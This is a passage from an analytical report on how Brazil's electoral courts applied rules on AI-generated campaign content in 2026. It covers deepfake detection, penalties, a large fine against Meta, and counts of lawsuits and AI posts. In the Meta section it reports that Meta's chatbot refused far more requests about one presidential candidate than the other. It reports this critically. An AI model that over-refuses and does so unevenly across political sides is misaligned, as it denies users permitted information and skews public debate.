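It is unclear how accurate detectors or human experts are with synthetic audio and video in Brazilian Portuguese, but research in other languages gives reasons for caution. In a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 people listened to speech in English or Mandarin and correctly identified the fakes 73% of the time. Voice cloning and detection have both changed a great deal since then.

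Detection software also does worse outside the laboratory. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online the year before, in dozens of languages. On a standard measure of accuracy, freely available detectors scored about half as well on this audio and video as on older test collections. Commercial tools did better, but still worse than human forensic analysts.

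A detector's false alarms matter as much as the fakes it misses. Suppose a tool catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. If half of the disputed recordings are fake, a flagged one is fake nine times out of ten. If only one in ten is fake, the tool would flag 90 fakes and 90 genuine recordings out of every 1,000, so a flagged recording is equally likely to be fake or genuine. Judges should therefore treat a detector's score as one piece of evidence and ask how its developers tested it on compressed Portuguese audio.

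#### Expert help from universities

Article 9-J lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies whose staff can investigate digital offences and AI. Candidates and parties can still hire experts elsewhere. It is unclear how many courts signed such agreements for 2026, or how often the experts took part in a case.

Their role in ordinary complaints may be small. After the runoff, the rapporteur of a suit against Meta's Brazilian subsidiary wrote that the fast procedure of article 96 does not allow for expert examination or complex technical evidence. According to the summary of his vote in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, complainants must bring proof that already shows the breach.

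This fits badly with article 9-J and with the Minas Gerais case in which a regional court overturned a judgment because no expert had examined the audio. A complainant who needs an expert has to find and pay for one before filing, which is easier for a presidential campaign than for a candidate for state deputy. The university experts would be more useful in slower cases about abuse of power, or if courts let them write a short opinion within a day and let both sides respond to it.

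The TSE also tried to stop some fakes from being made. In August it announced an agreement with ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, to create a list of "forbidden voices" belonging to candidates and electoral authorities. This could stop a careless user of that software, but someone determined to clone one of these voices can use another program.

### The penalties

| Measure | When it applies | Limits |
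|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | The content breaks an AI rule | The order must identify the post |
| Fine | A deepfake or harmful falsehood | R$5,000 to R$30,000 |
| Daily fine | Somebody disobeys a court order | The judge sets the amount |
| Suspension of a profile | Serious or repeated breaches | The judge must state how long it lasts |
| Removal of a profile | A fake or automated account repeatedly commits certain offences | The account holder must have a full defence |
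| Loss of candidacy or office | Serious abuse | A separate investigation and judgment |

Article 57-D sets the range for ordinary fines and was the basis for Evandro Leitão's fine. The person who published the content pays, and so does the candidate who benefits, if there is proof that he or she knew about it beforehand. The resolution links this fine to article 9-C, so the basis for fining a campaign over a missing label alone is less clear, and the order against Farias did not include a fine.

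A fine of R$30,000 may discourage a candidate for state deputy but not a presidential campaign. It is about 0.03% of the first-round spending limit for presidential candidates in 2022. A well-funded campaign could treat the fine as an advertising cost if a fake spread widely before a judge ordered its removal.

#### Fake profiles

Article 38-A, new in March, allows a judge to remove a whole profile if its owner is demonstrably fake, anonymous or does not exist outside the internet. The account must also have repeatedly committed electoral crimes or published falsehoods that an electoral court has recognised as a threat to the integrity of the election. Platforms may delete fake or automated profiles without a court order.

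A profile that uses AI to invent voters could therefore be removed, but the article does not cover a real person who posts the same videos under his own name. A judge can still suspend that person's account for a fixed time. Artigo 19 listed profile removal among its concerns about the March resolution. Requiring a full defence is a sensible protection against wrongful bans, but it also makes contested cases hard to finish before the vote.

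#### Loss of candidacy or office

The most serious penalties require an electoral judicial investigation (*ação de investigação judicial eleitoral*), a suit over abuse of power or misuse of the media. If the court finds serious abuse, it can cancel a candidacy or remove an elected politician, and bar those responsible from running for eight years. The complainant need not prove that the abuse changed the result, but must show that the circumstances were grave.

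The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), which the judges approved on the same day as the March resolution on advertising, treats any use of synthetic content that breaks the election rules as misuse of the media. Depending on the circumstances, it can also be abuse of political or economic power. Read literally, this would make one unlabelled cartoon an offence for which a president could lose his office. The statute requires the conduct to be grave, which should prevent that result, and Nunes Marques noted in his vote that the court may not create penalties that the law does not contain.

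In 2021 the TSE removed Fernando Francischini, a state deputy in Paraná, from office for spreading false claims about voting machines in a live online broadcast on election day in 2018. By then he had served most of his term.

The same delay could occur after 2026. By 21 October, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the court's inspector-general, who oversees such investigations, had admitted 12 suits about the presidential race. Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026) reports that lawyers close to the campaigns expected judgments nearer the 2030 elections. The court may rule sooner, since in 2023 it barred Jair Bolsonaro from office about ten months after a party filed suit against him. But if it ruled only in 2030, the president would already have served almost the whole term.

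After the runoff, O Dia's *TSE ainda irá julgar 29 ações eleitorais de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) counted 29 suits still awaiting judgment, 15 against Lula and 14 against Flávio. The rival campaigns had filed most of them. It is unclear how many involve AI.

### The R$7.5 million fine against Meta

The largest reported penalty connected with the AI rules was for disobeying court orders. Lula's coalition sued Meta's Brazilian subsidiary, alleging that the company restricted the reach of its posts and neglected its duties on AI labels, suspicious profiles and advertising. The TSE issued 17 orders, in force until the end of the runoff, with a daily fine for disobedience, and applied the main protections to both candidates. On 16 October, nine days before the runoff, the full court upheld the order that barred the company from restricting the candidates' reach and accounts.

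The rapporteur, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, assessed Meta's compliance after the vote. His conclusions on the AI measures and the suspicious accounts were mixed:

| Order | Bellizze's finding |
|---|---|
| Check the labels on 1,204 posts | Carried out |
| Finish investigating 255 allegedly inauthentic profiles | Carried out after the deadline |
| Correct the system for labelling synthetic content | Not proved |
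| Apply the same standard to both candidates in the Meta AI chatbot | Carried out only in part |

Meta's own data showed that its chatbot, Meta AI, had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other before the company made corrections. The summary of the vote does not identify which candidate had which rate. A gap of more than 73 percentage points is hard to reconcile with equal treatment, although different kinds of requests could explain part of it, and the figures do not prove that Meta intended to help either candidate. Outside researchers could not have measured the gap across real users' conversations.

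Bellizze set the fine at R$7.5 million, made up of three days at R$500,000 and six at R$1 million. He cited delay, incomplete compliance, and information that was vague, aggregated or in a foreign language. He did not find that the company had tried to favour a candidate, because the quick procedure could not establish intent. It is unclear whether the full court adopted his vote.

The case shows how a court can obtain information that platforms would not otherwise disclose, but also that doing so late has limits. Meta had not proved by the end of the runoff that its labelling system worked, and no fine could make up for the labels that voters had already missed.

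### Suits and rulings in 2026

There is no reliable total for AI complaints during the campaign. The best count of lawsuits covers all subjects and comes from journalists who searched the TSE's public database and included decisions up to 4 November. Bahia Notícias' *Lula e Flávio acionaram TSE quase mil vezes durante a campanha eleitoral* reports that the two campaigns filed at least 470 suits up to the first round and 529 during the runoff.

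| | Lula's campaign | Flávio's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Suits filed during the runoff | 243 | 286 |
| Full or partial wins | 75 | 78 |
| Wins as a share of suits | 31% | 27% |
| Decisions to remove posts or suspend advertising | At least 63 | At least 65 |

The count behind these percentages groups suits that the campaigns lost with any that they withdrew or that the court had not decided, so the court did not necessarily reject all the other requests. Partial and complete wins also count equally, so an order to add a label would have the same weight as the removal of an entire advertising campaign.

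The campaigns also inflated the number of suits by filing separate requests over the same episode, for example one each for X, Instagram and Facebook, according to a TSE judge who spoke anonymously. Meio News reports 804 suits about the presidential race by 21 October, compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018. The separate requests may explain some of the increase since 2022. Meio News describes the 2026 suits as technology-related, but it is unclear whether the earlier figures cover the same subjects and dates.

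Lula's lawyers counted 313 wins and 182 losses at the TSE between February and 21 October (Ramalho, 2026, *TSE dá a Lula mais vitórias que derrotas na campanha contra Flávio*). That is a success rate of 63%, twice what the journalists found for the runoff. The lawyers had an obvious interest in the result, covered a longer period, and may have counted cases in which they successfully defended Lula.

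In a narrower count, researchers at the law school IDP and the legal database Jusbrasil found 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026*. The baseline for the 356% rise in the headline is unclear. If it is 2025, a large increase would be almost automatic, because Brazil held no regular elections that year.

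The 2024 figures are not a good comparison either. The 310 rulings from that year that Leite and Azeredo studied came from regional panels and only had to mention artificial intelligence to be included. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* (2024) also studied regional courts' decisions, but selected those about deepfakes. In 2024 most cases began with local judges, while in 2026 they began in the regional courts or the TSE. The same number of complaints could therefore produce more high-court rulings in 2026.

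The numbers are also of little use for judging consistency. In late September, *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) described a project that found new interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them. By then, regional judges had had less than a month to apply the TSE's new definition of a deepfake.

### How much AI content circulated

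Fact-checkers and researchers collected hundreds of examples, but none of these collections covered all the AI content in the campaign. The Observatório IA nas Eleições, a project of the research groups Data Privacy Brasil and Aláfia Lab, looked at posts from before the official campaign. *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório* (Balduino, 2026) reported its results. Lupa collected suspect posts and messages in the first days of the campaign (*Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos*, Crítica, 2026) and later published its longer VigIA survey.

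| Count | Period | AI items | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatório IA nas Eleições | 1 January to 16 August | 413 | Nearly two-thirds unlabelled; about 60% satire |
| Lupa's early count | 16 to 26 August | 282 of 314 suspect items | Most were deepfakes; 37 unlabelled items on official accounts |
| Lupa's VigIA | 40 days of the campaign | 920 | 554 deepfakes; 371 items labelled |

About 40% of the posts in the VigIA survey had a label, a slightly higher share than in the pre-campaign count. This is weak evidence of improvement, because different teams chose the posts. Lupa's two counts are easier to compare. They average about 26 AI items a day in the first 11 days and 23 a day over the longer period, which suggests neither a surge nor a sharp fall, though they could also reflect how many items the checkers had time to examine.

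Lupa used "deepfake" for artificial content that simulates a real person's appearance, voice or identity. The court's September definition is narrower, so not all of Lupa's deepfakes are illegal under it. The observatory's 250 satirical items may also include both harmless cartoons and lifelike videos that mock a candidate.

Lula was the most frequent subject in both projects. The observatory found 112 items that artificially reproduced his image or voice, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA*. In Lupa's early count, he appeared 115 times and Flávio 56. The observatory ranked Flávio and the PL first for improper use of AI, but a count of posts does not measure how many people saw them.

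Facebook had the most items in Lupa's early count, with 202, followed by Instagram with 62. Facebook may have led partly because fact-checkers can search its public posts much more easily than private WhatsApp groups.

### Complaints that the court did too much or too little

Critics on the right accused the TSE of censorship. Ramalho, writing in the conservative newspaper Gazeta do Povo, objected that the court had removed advertisements and posts linking Lula to organised crime. He also thought that Supreme Court justices close to Lula had influenced important cases. This criticism is strongest on the content of political speech. When a judge orders an accusation removed, the judge is deciding what a campaign may say about its opponent, whereas voters can still see the accusation if the order only requires a label on an AI video.

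Critics on the other side said that Nunes Marques had favoured Flávio. Their main example had little to do with AI. He twice ordered the removal of "Exército do Lula", a pro-Lula WhatsApp channel that Flávio's lawyers accused of spreading false news. Villas Bôas Cueva had refused to remove it, and restored it after the first order. Nunes Marques let the channel operate only after Lula's campaign had registered it with the court. Whichever judge was right, opposite orders from the same court about a channel with about 10 million subscribers were bad for legal certainty.

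In the runoff, the two campaigns won almost the same number of cases, and each obtained more than 60 removals or suspensions. These figures are some evidence against both accusations, because they make consistently one-sided enforcement less likely. There could still have been bias in a few important cases, since one side could have gained much more than the other from a similar number of wins.

The evidence that the court did too little about AI is stronger. Lupa's founder, Cristina Tardáguila, pointed out that the 37 unlabelled items on official accounts came from candidates and parties with a duty to disclose their use of AI. Those were the easiest breaches to pursue because the court knew who owned the accounts. Judges can order the removal of irregular advertising without a complaint, though the TSE can fairly reply that they cannot fine anyone unless a party, candidate or prosecutor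 complains.
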